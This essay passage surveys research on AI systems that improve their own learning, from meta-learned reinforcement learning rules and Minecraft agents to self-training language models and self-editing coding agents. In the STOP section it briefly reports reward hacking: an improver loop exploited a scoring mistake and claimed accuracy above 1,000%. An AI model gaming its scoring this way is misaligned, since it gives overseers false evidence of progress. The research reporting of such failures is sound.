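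These programs evolved into neural networks trained by gradient descent, the method of small error-reducing changes that *microgpt* uses. In other runs, the researchers started with a working algorithm and let evolution adapt it. When learners were at risk of overfitting, or memorising their examples instead of finding patterns, evolution produced programs that resembled dropout, a standard technique that adds randomness to guard against this. When learners had to learn quickly, it produced programs that began with large changes and made them gradually smaller. The practical gain was modest, because the tasks were small and people had known these techniques for years. But the experiment shows that a starting system doesn't need a learning procedure if it has a way to search for one and a score that ranks even bad learners.

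A later project, *disco rl* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), found a better learning procedure than those people had designed. In reinforcement learning, a rule determines how an agent (a program that acts) changes in response to the results of its actions. *Disco rl* replaced the hand-written rule with a second neural network, which takes in what an agent did and what followed, and outputs targets towards which the agent should adjust its behaviour and predictions. Many agents learned under this rule in different games, and the researchers' program kept adjusting the rule so that agents following it earned more reward.

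The resulting rule outperformed earlier hand-designed rules on the 57 Atari games. The researchers had not specified what the agents should predict, and the agents came to predict useful things such as large rewards in the near future. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the rule also worked in games that the researchers had not used to find it, including NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. A second rule, found with a more varied set of 103 environments, performed even better.

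This comes close to what Yudkowsky called strong self-improvement, since the search improves how agents learn. However, the outer process that adjusts the rule stayed fixed, and people chose the games. The comparison between the two rules suggests that the quality of the learning procedure depended on the variety of the environments, although the bigger search may have helped in other ways. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had rarely compared methods for finding such rules, so it is hard to tell how much depends on the method.

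### Diamonds in Minecraft

Board games are small worlds in which every move is visible. Minecraft is a video game with a huge landscape in which players dig, build and make tools. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a table and a wooden pickaxe, use that pickaxe to dig stone for a better one, smelt iron for an even better one, and then find the diamond deep underground.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) reported in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* that the program DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without any examples of human play. DreamerV3 learns a world model, which predicts what will happen after each possible action, and practises using those predictions. The researchers used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, from controlling simulated robots to playing video games. All of the agents they trained in Minecraft found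 diamonds within 100 million steps, or about two months of playing time. Every attempt took place in a new landscape, so an agent could not memorise where to dig.

The agents had help discovering the chain. In every attempt, they earned a reward the first time they reached each of twelve milestones, including a log, each kind of pickaxe and finally the diamond. These rewards serve the same purpose as the rewards for simpler operations in Lenski and colleagues' experiment. The researchers also let agents make each tool with a single command and made blocks break faster than normal. So although DreamerV3 started with almost no knowledge of Minecraft, people who knew the game very well had designed its feedback.

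| System | Built in | Learned | How far it transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Rules, search, board-shaped network | Which moves and positions are good | The method worked for three games, but each trained network plays one |
| MuZero | Search, list of legal moves in the current position | The same, plus a model of the game | The method worked for 60 games, but each trained network plays one |
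| AutoML-Zero | Simple mathematical operations, three-part programs, selection | Neural networks and gradient descent | Evolution adapted the algorithms to different kinds of task |
| Rule found by Oh and colleagues | Agent's network, method for adjusting the rule | How an agent should learn from rewards | The rule worked in unfamiliar games, but each agent had to learn its game from the beginning |
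| DreamerV3 | Method for learning a world model, twelve rewards in Minecraft | A model of each world and how to act in it | The method worked for over 150 tasks, and trained agents coped with new landscapes |

In all five cases, the method is much more general than the trained systems it produces, none of which has general capability. Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and the one for chess can't play shogi. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong, which is true of the method but not of the individual networks. Marcus points out that such a network might need retraining from scratch even for a board of a different size, or for a version of Go in which the aim is to lose. A person who knows the game could try either immediately.

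A network trained only on chess has no opportunity to learn anything else, however good its learning procedure is, so its narrow abilities don't show that the starting system was too simple. To find out whether a simple procedure can produce a single system with broad abilities, researchers had to use a much broader environment.

### A short program and sixty terabytes of text

Language models had that breadth. The sizes below are rough estimates based on two examples from the first section, the training program nanochat and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. They assume 40 characters per line of code, two bytes per parameter and four bytes per token of text.

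| Part | Amount | Approximate size | Size relative to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training program | 8,000 lines | 0.3 megabytes | 1 |
| Trained parameters | 70 billion | 140 gigabytes | 400,000 |
| Training text | 15 trillion tokens | 60 terabytes | 200 million |

Meta didn't use nanochat to train Llama 3, and a large company's code is longer. But even a program a hundred times longer than nanochat would take up only 30 megabytes, a tiny fraction of the size of either the training text or the trained parameters. The trained parameters have about 0.07 bits of space for each token of text, far too little to store a copy of the text, so training has to keep patterns that are useful in many places and lose most of the detail.

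By late 2026, systems built on such models had abilities that few people had expected from text prediction. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous conjecture about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to difficult tasks. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s that is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. In the same month, people working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. These systems also do long practical jobs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days.

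The models are less reliable than these successes suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question. The gap means that on roughly one question in ten, the best models can find the answer but don't find it every time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

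A drop from 97% to 86% is mild compared with KataGo's losses to its adversaries, but the tests aren't equivalent. Kelly and colleagues wrote a fixed set of questions, whereas the adversaries in Go kept searching until they found a strategy that worked. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues included language models among the systems that fail badly when someone searches for their weak points this way. The models of late 2026 are therefore general but only partly robust.

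Even so, they settle part of the dispute about simple starts. A short program applied to an untrained network can produce general capability when the network has a large capacity and a rich environment. Programmers didn't write separate subsystems for memory, concepts and reasoning, which Yudkowsky thought they would have to get right before learning could take over. They also didn't write down common sense by hand, as Lenat's team did for Cyc. Minsky's explanation of why the baby machines stalled holds up better, because the network has to develop its own ways to represent knowledge and apparently does. His mistake was to think that a mass of numbers couldn't provide them.

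One could object that the program is not the whole design. Engineers chose the type of network after years of trying others, and they improved it from one generation of models to the next. Companies also train models further after pretraining, using human ratings and problems whose answers a computer can check. This work resembles the help that Turing expected from his experimenter, and it is a fair reason not to call the history of language models bootstrapping. It is a weaker reason to doubt the claim about short programs, because the finished recipe is still short. Anybody can run nanochat and get a small chatbot without repeating the research that led to it.

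Language models are not evidence of how a simple learner would do in a poor environment, because their training text contains the results of thousands of years of human learning, including the concepts, explanations and corrected mistakes that a lone learner would have to discover. Human writing also provides a gradual series of tasks. A network can reduce its error a little by learning which letters are common, more by learning words and grammar, and more again by learning facts and how arguments work, so at almost every stage there is something it can learn next. If the 60 terabytes count as part of the starting system, that system is among the most complex ever built.

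The text a model learns from doesn't limit what it can do, though. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was not in any existing text, so a system that starts from human knowledge can go on to find things that no human knew. Developers now have models practise on problems the models produce, much as AlphaZero produced its own opponents. Other researchers have trained models on no more language than a child hears, which comes closer to testing how much of the written record is necessary. Neither the game-playing programs nor the language models have yet shown that a system can gain broad abilities without human examples, because the game-playing programs gained only narrow abilities and the language models learned from human examples.

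### Attempts to do without human data

Two new companies are trying to close this gap. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton argued for doing so in a 2025 paper on what they call the "Era of Experience". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, they predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience, and that this experience will eventually far exceed the human data that models learn from today. The agents would adapt continuously over months or years, using world models to predict the results of their actions.

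Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. He wants to build a learner that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", with AlphaZero as the main precedent. Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) reported in April that the company had raised $1.1 billion without an established commercial product. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) lists Junhyuk Oh, who led the study that found a learning rule by machine, among the new cofounders. The company will train its systems on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google Cloud, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026).

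Sutton founded Oak Lab in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed. In June 2026 he had argued that generative AI imitates well but cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate what it produces, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. The mathematical proofs of the following autumn count against this, at least for whole systems. A language model doesn't need perfect judgment of its own work if a separate program can check the proofs it proposes. Sutton's argument is stronger in fields where no such check exists, but an agent that learns from experience would face the same difficulty there. AlphaZero received the result of every game it played, and DreamerV3 received twelve rewards that people had chosen for it.

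Oak Lab's founders also doubt that an artificial world could be rich enough. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an episode of the investment firm Sequoia Capital's podcast, they call synthetic data a big mistake and argue that the real world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's picture of the world will therefore always be a rough approximation that it has to keep updating. This fits the evidence from Go, where KataGo was unprepared for positions it seldom reached by itself, even after millions of games in a perfectly simulated world. But an agent in the real world can't play 44 million games in nine hours, so it would have to learn much more from each experience than AlphaZero did.

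Neither company wants to start with a small capacity. Ineffable Intelligence has bought access to some of the most powerful chips available, and Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on only 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). By early December 2026, neither company had published a result showing that an agent can gain broad abilities without human data. Such a result would show only that a learner with a very large capacity can manage without the written record.

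## Language models trained on their own output

A pretrained language model can keep learning without more human text by attempting new problems and training on the attempts that worked. Researchers have applied the same method to weaker and stronger starting models, which is the most direct test so far of whether the starting model matters.

### Why a weak start learns slowly

The loop has three steps:

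1. The model writes one or more answers to each problem, usually with its reasoning.
2. A verifier decides which answers pass. It can be an answer key, a set of tests, a person or the model itself.
3. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the passing answers more likely, and the updated model goes back to step 1.

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem eight times, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If all eight fail, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from them. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a group contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸.

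| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 8 with a success | Average number of groups until one has a success | Groups of 32 with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | About 2 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 13 | 28% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 125 | 3% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0008% | 125,000 | 0.003% |

In groups of eight attempts, a model that succeeds one time in ten gets a group with at least one success about 70 times as often as a model that succeeds one time in a thousand. Its lead then tends to grow, because each such group can raise its success rate further. Larger groups don't solve the weaker model's problem, since 32 attempts take four times as much computation as eight and are only about four times as likely to include a success. Robot designers call this need for a first success the bootstrap problem. Here the problem is a matter of degree, because a success rate of 0.001 slows learning without stopping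 it. However, an experiment with a fixed budget may end before anyone can tell slow learning from none.

Problems can also be too easy. At a success rate of 0.9, all eight attempts succeed in 43% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups either. The problems therefore have to get harder as the model improves.

### A model that couldn't get started

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) was an early version of the loop. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and showed it a few worked examples. GPT-J then wrote out its reasoning and an answer for thousands of questions. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the original model on it, and used the result for the next round. When GPT-J got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to that answer,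 and trained on the reasoning as if there had been no hint. Without hints, the loop stops once the model solves no new questions, because the questions it gets wrong add no training data.

At first GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit additions right. After one round of training with hints it got 32% of them right, and after 16 rounds it got 89.5% of all the sums right, including sums of five-digit numbers. Without hints, it was generally poor at adding numbers of a given length until it could add numbers one digit shorter. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, its score rose from 36.6% to 72.5%, almost as good as a model 30 times larger trained to give answers without reasoning. The gain on school mathematics was much smaller, from 3.1% to 10.7%.

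The same method failed with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, which couldn't get started even on addition. Zelikman and colleagues concluded that the first round works only if the model already does better than chance.

A first success may not start this process, however, if the model reached it through luck or bad reasoning. On a question with five options, a guess is right 20% of the time, so the loop also trains the model on bad reasoning that happened to give the right answer. The researchers made GPT-J's answers more random to get more successes on hard problems. This worked, but more of the correct answers came with faulty reasoning, and the model ended up worse.

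### Rewriting the program around the model

An optimising compiler soon runs out of ways to improve its own code. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) guessed that it might gain 20% in the first round, 3% in the second, and nothing after a few more.

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program, the improver, that takes a piece of code and a way to score it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. They then ran the improver on its own code. They scored each new improver by how well it improved a solution to another task. That task was to work out which bits in a ten-bit string determine its label, given examples of which some were mislabelled.

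Average performance rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 as the model, but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 12% of the runs with GPT-3.5 produced an improvement of at least 3%. GPT-3.5's ideas were often reasonable but badly implemented, and some of its changes did little harm to a short solution but damaged the longer improver. The original improver had scored slightly higher with GPT-3.5 (65%) than with GPT-4 (61%), so initial performance on the task was a poor guide to which model could improve the improver.

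GPT-4 got further than Yampolskiy's example because it could introduce methods that the original improver lacked, such as keeping several promising candidates instead of one. An improver it wrote worked better than the original on five tasks not used in its development. It raised the score on one of them, a logic problem called 3-SAT, from 21% to 75%. But STOP could not improve the language model that its ideas came from, which never changed. The loop also exploited a mistake in the scoring, as Eurisko had done forty years earlier. One program returned its predictions in an unexpected format and received an accuracy of over 1,000%.

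### The habits that Llama lacked

GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in too many ways for STOP to reveal which difference mattered. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two models with about 3 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, and then changed one of them to find out what it was missing. Both models practised Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, the player can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

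Both models started with similarly low scores and had the same reinforcement learning for 250 steps. Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. The arithmetic of first successes can't explain this, because the two began with about the same success rate. Gandhi and colleagues looked instead at how the models worked, and counted four habits:

- checking a result;
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working;
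- setting intermediate goals;
- working backwards from the target.

Qwen did all four more often than Llama before the training began. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what occurs in successful attempts, so it had little to strengthen in Llama.

The researchers then trained Llama briefly on examples of these habits, written by another model, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now did as well as Qwen, even when every example ended in a wrong answer, so it had not simply learned correct solutions. When the examples were the same length but filled with meaningless placeholders, Llama's score stayed at 30% to 35%, which rules out the possibility that it only needed more space to write. During the reinforcement learning, the model that had learned all four habits checked and backtracked more, and largely stopped using the other two.

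They got a similar result without using any Countdown examples. They sorted mathematical web pages by whether these habits appeared in them, used a model to rewrite the pages as questions with reasoning and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of one kind or the other. Llama improved about as much as Qwen after training on the pages with the habits, but only a little after training on the pages without them. Language models normally train on trillions of tokens, so this added very little to Llama's training data.

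This experiment comes close to the test that could settle what holds a stalled system back, because it changed Llama's initial habits while keeping the network, the task and the feedback the same. It supports Yudkowsky's claim that a learner can stall because it lacks a part. But the missing part was a habit that Llama could pick up from a small amount of text, not a new subsystem for programmers to design. Llama didn't bootstrap, since people diagnosed the problem and supplied the remedy. Nobody ran the unmodified Llama long enough to find out whether it would have developed the habits by itself, and a single puzzle is a narrow basis for conclusions about other subjects.

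### When the model marks its own work

STaR and the Countdown experiments relied on known answers or fixed rules. If a model could judge its own answers well enough, it could improve on problems that nobody has solved. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model can gain this way. Its generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers a model keeps after filtering its own output, minus the accuracy before filtering.

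Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right and, when it checks them, accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 right ones and 24 wrong ones, so 57% of the accepted answers are right. The gap between this and the original 40% is 17 percentage points. If the model accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero and training on the accepted answers would achieve nothing.

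With almost every method of checking, the smallest models Song and colleagues tested had no positive gap, although they got some answers right. Larger models had a positive gap, and with some methods it grew steadily with pretraining compute, once the researchers adjusted for how much room each model had to improve. Parameter count alone did not determine whether a model improved. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters did, but the Llama-2 model of the same size did not.

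The gap also depended on the task. On trivia questions it was below one percentage point even for a model with 72 billion parameters, because a model that can't answer a question usually can't check an answer to it either. A finished Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to fill in, but the model still has to be able to check it, and among the Qwen-2 models only the one with 72 billion parameters benefited from filtering on small 4 × 4 puzzles. Its accuracy rose from about 9% to 26%, while the model with 7 billion parameters stayed at about 2%.

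If the model in the example kept judging equally well, each round of training would double the odds of a right answer, and its accuracy would rise from 40% to 57%, 73% and 84%. But when Song and colleagues repeated the loop with real models on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, for models from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models' answers also became less varied. The researchers suspect that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on convincing wrong ones. A stronger start therefore let self-improvement begin but didn't make it last longer. AlphaZero kept improving for much longer under rules that scored every game correctly.

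### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Even with a perfect verifier, the loop may only make a model better at finding answers it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For example, a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

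Researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the original version of a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than the trained version. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved in 256 attempts kept falling.

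Wrong reasoning can reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original model's rarest successes. The model had solved 25 of the hardest questions in a set of school mathematics problems, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one valid argument. The solutions from models trained with reinforcement learning were also ones that the original models were already likely to write. Yue and colleagues concluded that the ability came from pretraining and that reinforcement learning had only made it easier to reach. Training a weaker model on a stronger model's reasoning, however, did let it solve new problems.

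A group-based method can easily narrow a model in this way. Problems with a success rate of 0.1 provide far more useful groups than those with a rate of 0.001, so training mostly strengthens whatever works on the easier problems. If this makes other approaches less likely, the model may lose its rare successes on the harder ones. Increasing the number of attempts from 8 to 32 helped slightly in Yue and colleagues' experiments, but the original model still overtook the trained one.

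Making rare successes common is still useful for bootstrapping, because a skill that works only once in 256 attempts becomes usable as a step in a longer task if training makes it work every time. "Already able" is also a loose description, since even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof. The important question is whether repeated training on new problems can take a model beyond what the original could reach in any practical number of attempts.

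Several later studies argue that training can give a model new abilities. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that much longer training on a wider range of tasks let a model solve some problems that the original model failed however many times it tried. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that giving the model problems in a suitable order can have a similar effect.

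Other studies tested whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could solve puzzles with more numbers and new arrangements of the steps. The models learned solutions that divide the work evenly between two parts before ones that need one long chain. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems where the second needs the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69% after this training and 40% after training on ordinary problems, while a model with 30 billion scored 78% and 58%.

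Training a model on skills separately often doesn't teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models became good at individual mathematical skills but almost always failed when a problem needed two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on individual skills may not prepare a model to combine them, while training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

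*Select and Improve* (2026) contains the clearest comparison of starting points. The researchers had models practise on chains of three to five algebra problems. Models that had already studied examples with two problems improved a great deal and learned to handle the longer chains. Models that had the individual skills but had never seen them combined did not improve at all. This conflicts with an experiment by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had. Nobody has yet established which difference between the experiments explains the conflict.

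The replies to Yue and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can add ability under some conditions, often when the practice problems require the new combination. Yue and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters after fairly short training, and they left open whether much more training would change the result. As in the Llama experiment, a few examples of the right kind at the start can determine whether any amount of practice helps.

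### Tasks the model makes for itself

If the model also writes the problems, people no longer have to supply them. In Absolute Zero (Zhao et al., 2025), one model both writes and solves programming tasks, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. There are three kinds of task. For a program that doubles a number and adds one, the model may have to predict the output for 3, find an input that gives 7, or work out the program from examples of inputs and outputs. However, the system starts with a model already trained on an enormous amount of code written by people.

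Training a language model on its own output resembles self-play in Go, except that a model that sets its own tasks can make them trivial or impossible. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that such systems tend to improve quickly, then level off or get worse within a few rounds. For example, Absolute Zero's task-setter tended to drift towards programs that just return their input.

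Liu and colleagues argue that self-play can continue only if the tasks contain more and more that the model can learn. They measured this with epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. Stronger models generally set tasks with more structure, and tasks that involved inferring a program from examples had more structure than tasks that involved predicting a program's output. Over repeated rounds of self-play, however, the amount of structure fluctuated wildly instead of growing, while the model became worse at solving problems and its tasks became repetitive.

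To keep such a system going, they recommend improving the task-setter and the verifier along with the solver, increasing the model's capacity, and having the system look for information outside itself. These proposals are reasonable, but their small experiments show only that self-play stalled when the structure didn't increase. None of the experiments includes a system that kept improving because the structure increased.

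In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly. They trained one model to write practice text for another and rewarded it when the text led the second model to extract more structure. The second model did better on a set of language tests after practising on this text than after practising on text from a model without this training. This is evidence that learnable structure is worth aiming for, though it doesn't show how long such gains can last.

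### Model collapse

A model that trains on everything it writes, without a verifier, can gradually lose what it learned. Suppose a phrase appears in one in a thousand sentences, and the next model trains only on a thousand sentences written by the current one. The chance that the phrase appears in none of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, neither the next model nor any later one can learn the phrase from its predecessors. Common phrases are much less likely to disappear, so each generation tends to be less varied than the one before. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called this process model collapse and demonstrated it in language models and simpler systems.

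In their experiments, new data largely or completely replaced the old. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the original human data and added each generation's output to it, and the models did not collapse. They also proved that, for a simple statistical model, the error keeps growing if new data replace the old but stays below a fixed limit if the data accumulate.

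The limit on error doesn't make generated text as good as human text. Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), cited in Zhang and colleagues' work on introspection, found that even a small share of generated data can stop a larger training set from giving better results. Both findings can be true because error can stay within a limit and still stop falling. Neither applies directly to a loop with a good verifier, since a verifier that rejects bad answers adds information the model didn't have. Model collapse is therefore a strong reason to keep human data and check new data, but it doesn't prove that models can't learn from their own work.

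### Agents that edit their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) develops the idea behind STOP by keeping many versions of a program instead of one. It starts with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit code. An agent from the collection edits its own code, the system tests the new version on programming problems, and versions that work join the collection. A version that scores badly can still lead to a good one through later edits. The system raised its score from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test that uses several programming languages.

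Its improvements can build on each other because an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that this works only for programming, since an agent that became better at writing poetry would be no better at changing its code. A fixed procedure written by people also determines what each agent should improve. Their system, DGM-Hyperagents, combines the part that solves tasks and the part that makes changes into one program that can edit both.

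The first version of the system was deliberately simple. It answered each task with a single request to a language model, and had one tool for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system made about as much progress on Polyglot as the Darwin Gödel Machine, and also improved at reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for robots. It developed useful methods that nobody had written into it, including a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked.

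The researchers then gave agents that had developed on papers and robots an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. These agents were good at producing better graders, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes changes. This is some of the best evidence so far for strong self-improvement, because the system had become better at improving itself and could apply that ability to another subject. Eurisko's attempts to improve its own method of improvement had produced only bugs.

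People still chose the tasks and the scoring, and in the main experiments they fixed the rule for choosing which agents to develop further. The language model stayed the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish unlimited or accelerating improvement. The system started simple only in that its first program was short, because the language model it relies on had already learned to program from human code. STOP's failures with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral suggest that the same short program would achieve much less with a weaker model.

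## Machine experiments that change only the start of training

Weaker and stronger language models differ in size, training text and much else. To isolate the effect of a poor start, researchers train the same network twice for the same final task and change only the early conditions: what it sees first, how much it can remember, or which parameters it starts with.

### Elman's case for starting small

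*Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993) trained a small network to predict the next word in an invented language. The language's sentences followed a few rules of English grammar, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls". To predict "see" rather than "sees", the network had to keep track of the plural subject "boys", even though another verb and noun came in between. The network was recurrent, meaning that after each word it copied its internal state and took the copy as input along with the next word. This copy was its only memory of the earlier words.

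When Elman trained the network on the full language from the beginning, it failed, even on the sentences it had practised. It sometimes got the main verb right after a long interruption but then made a mistake with a verb right next to its subject. He tried other starting parameters, network designs and training settings, and it still failed.

He then divided the training into five stages, each with 10,000 new sentences that the network read five times. The first stage had only simple sentences. Complex sentences contained clauses like "who chase dogs", and their share rose by 25 percentage points at each later stage until every sentence was complex. This time the network learned the language and could handle new sentences.

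Children hear complicated sentences from the start, so Elman also kept the language the same throughout training and changed the network's memory instead. In the first stage, he erased the copied state after every three or four words. He gradually lengthened the interval to six or seven words, and in the last stage he stopped erasing it. The first stage took 12 readings instead of five because much of the text was noise to a network with such a short memory. The final result was as good as with staged sentences.

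Elman explained both successes in the same way. The network had to learn which words are nouns and verbs, which are singular and plural, which verbs take objects, and how clauses fit inside one another. All of these interact in complex sentences, and a network that has to learn them all at once can settle on a partly wrong solution that works fairly often. A network that sees only simple sentences, or remembers only short pieces of long ones, can learn about the words before it has to deal with clauses inside clauses. What it has learned then narrows the search for how clauses fit together. This explanation fitted the psychologist Elissa Newport's "less is more" hypothesis, that children's limited memory helps them learn language.

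Elman also described a problem where starting small fails. The function XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. If the trainer withholds the case where both inputs are 1, the other three cases also fit a different rule, which gives 1 whenever at least one input is 1. The network learns that rule, and when the missing case appears, it typically can't correct itself, because it doesn't store earlier examples and can change its parameters only in small steps. Starting with simplified data is therefore safe only if the rules that fit it also fit the later data.

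### Rohde and Plaut's failure to replicate it

Four years later, Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, repeated the experiment with staged sentences and got the opposite result. They used the same kind of network, but other parts of the experiment differed:

| | Elman | Rohde and Plaut |
|---|---|---|
| Rules about meaning | None | In five of six grammars: for example, only people can walk something, and it must be a dog |
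| Starting parameters | Between −0.001 and 0.001 | Between −1 and 1 |
| Learning rate (the size of each change) | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| Standard for judging predictions | Word frequencies counted in sample sentences | Exact probabilities calculated from the grammar |
| Full language from the start | Failed | Succeeded |

Rohde and Plaut trained 240 networks, 20 for each combination of six grammars and two training schedules. Half were trained on 26 passes through a collection in which 75% of the sentences were complex. The other half started with simple sentences and moved in stages to the same collection, also with 26 passes in total. Staged training gave no better results with any grammar and worse results overall. On the grammar most like Elman's, training on the full language from the start reduced the average error from 2.6 to 0.024. These networks made nearly perfect predictions in sentences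 with up to one relative clause.

The advantage of starting with the full language was larger in the more English-like grammars, where a clause gives clues about the noun it describes. For instance, "who bark" suggests that the noun is "dogs". Such clues help the network keep track of the subject until the main verb arrives, so it has less need for a simplified start.

They did find one case where starting small helped. They removed every connection between a noun and the clause attached to it, including singular-plural agreement, and made every sentence in the final collection complex. Staging then cut the error from 0.105 to 0.064. In this language the network has to keep the noun in memory while it processes unrelated words, which rarely happens in real languages.

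Rohde and Plaut also copied Elman's settings as closely as they could. Starting with the full language still gave a lower error than staged training (0.088 against 0.107), but both errors were more than 20 times the 0.0042 they got with their own settings. So Elman's network probably failed on the full language because of its settings, not because the grammar was too hard. They never reproduced his success with staged training, so why it worked remains unexplained.

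Their longer paper, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (Rohde and Plaut, 1999), extended the result to limited memory. Neither simplified sentences nor limited memory was necessary, and both harmed learning as the language became more English-like. Their explanation is that recurrent networks already learn connections between neighbouring words before longer ones. Simplified sentences duplicate this order, and they also lead the network to store what it learns in a form that it later has to rebuild.

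### Easy-to-hard ordering in language models

Curriculum learning means presenting training examples in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. The largest collection of tests of this method comes from the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on about as much language as a child hears. The main limit is 100 million words, roughly 100,000 times less than Llama 3's training text, and a smaller track allows 10 million.

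In the first round, 13 of 31 teams tried a curriculum, sorting the text by sentence length, word rarity, grammatical complexity and other measures. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that most saw no consistent improvement. Only one team's curriculum produced a significant improvement. Another entry, CLIMB, systematically compared curricula that ordered the text, gradually enlarged the vocabulary or made the prediction task harder over time, and none led to broad gains.

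The winning model instead had a better network design, in which each layer's input is a weighted mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers. It scored 0.74 overall on tests of grammar and language understanding, compared with 0.71 for a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens. On the main grammar test, where a model has to pick the correct sentence from a pair, the best entries were only about 3% below humans. However, the winner was trained on its 100 million words more than 450 times, the equivalent of 45 billion words. No child could take in that many words, so the result is better evidence of what a small amount of text contains than of how children learn from it.

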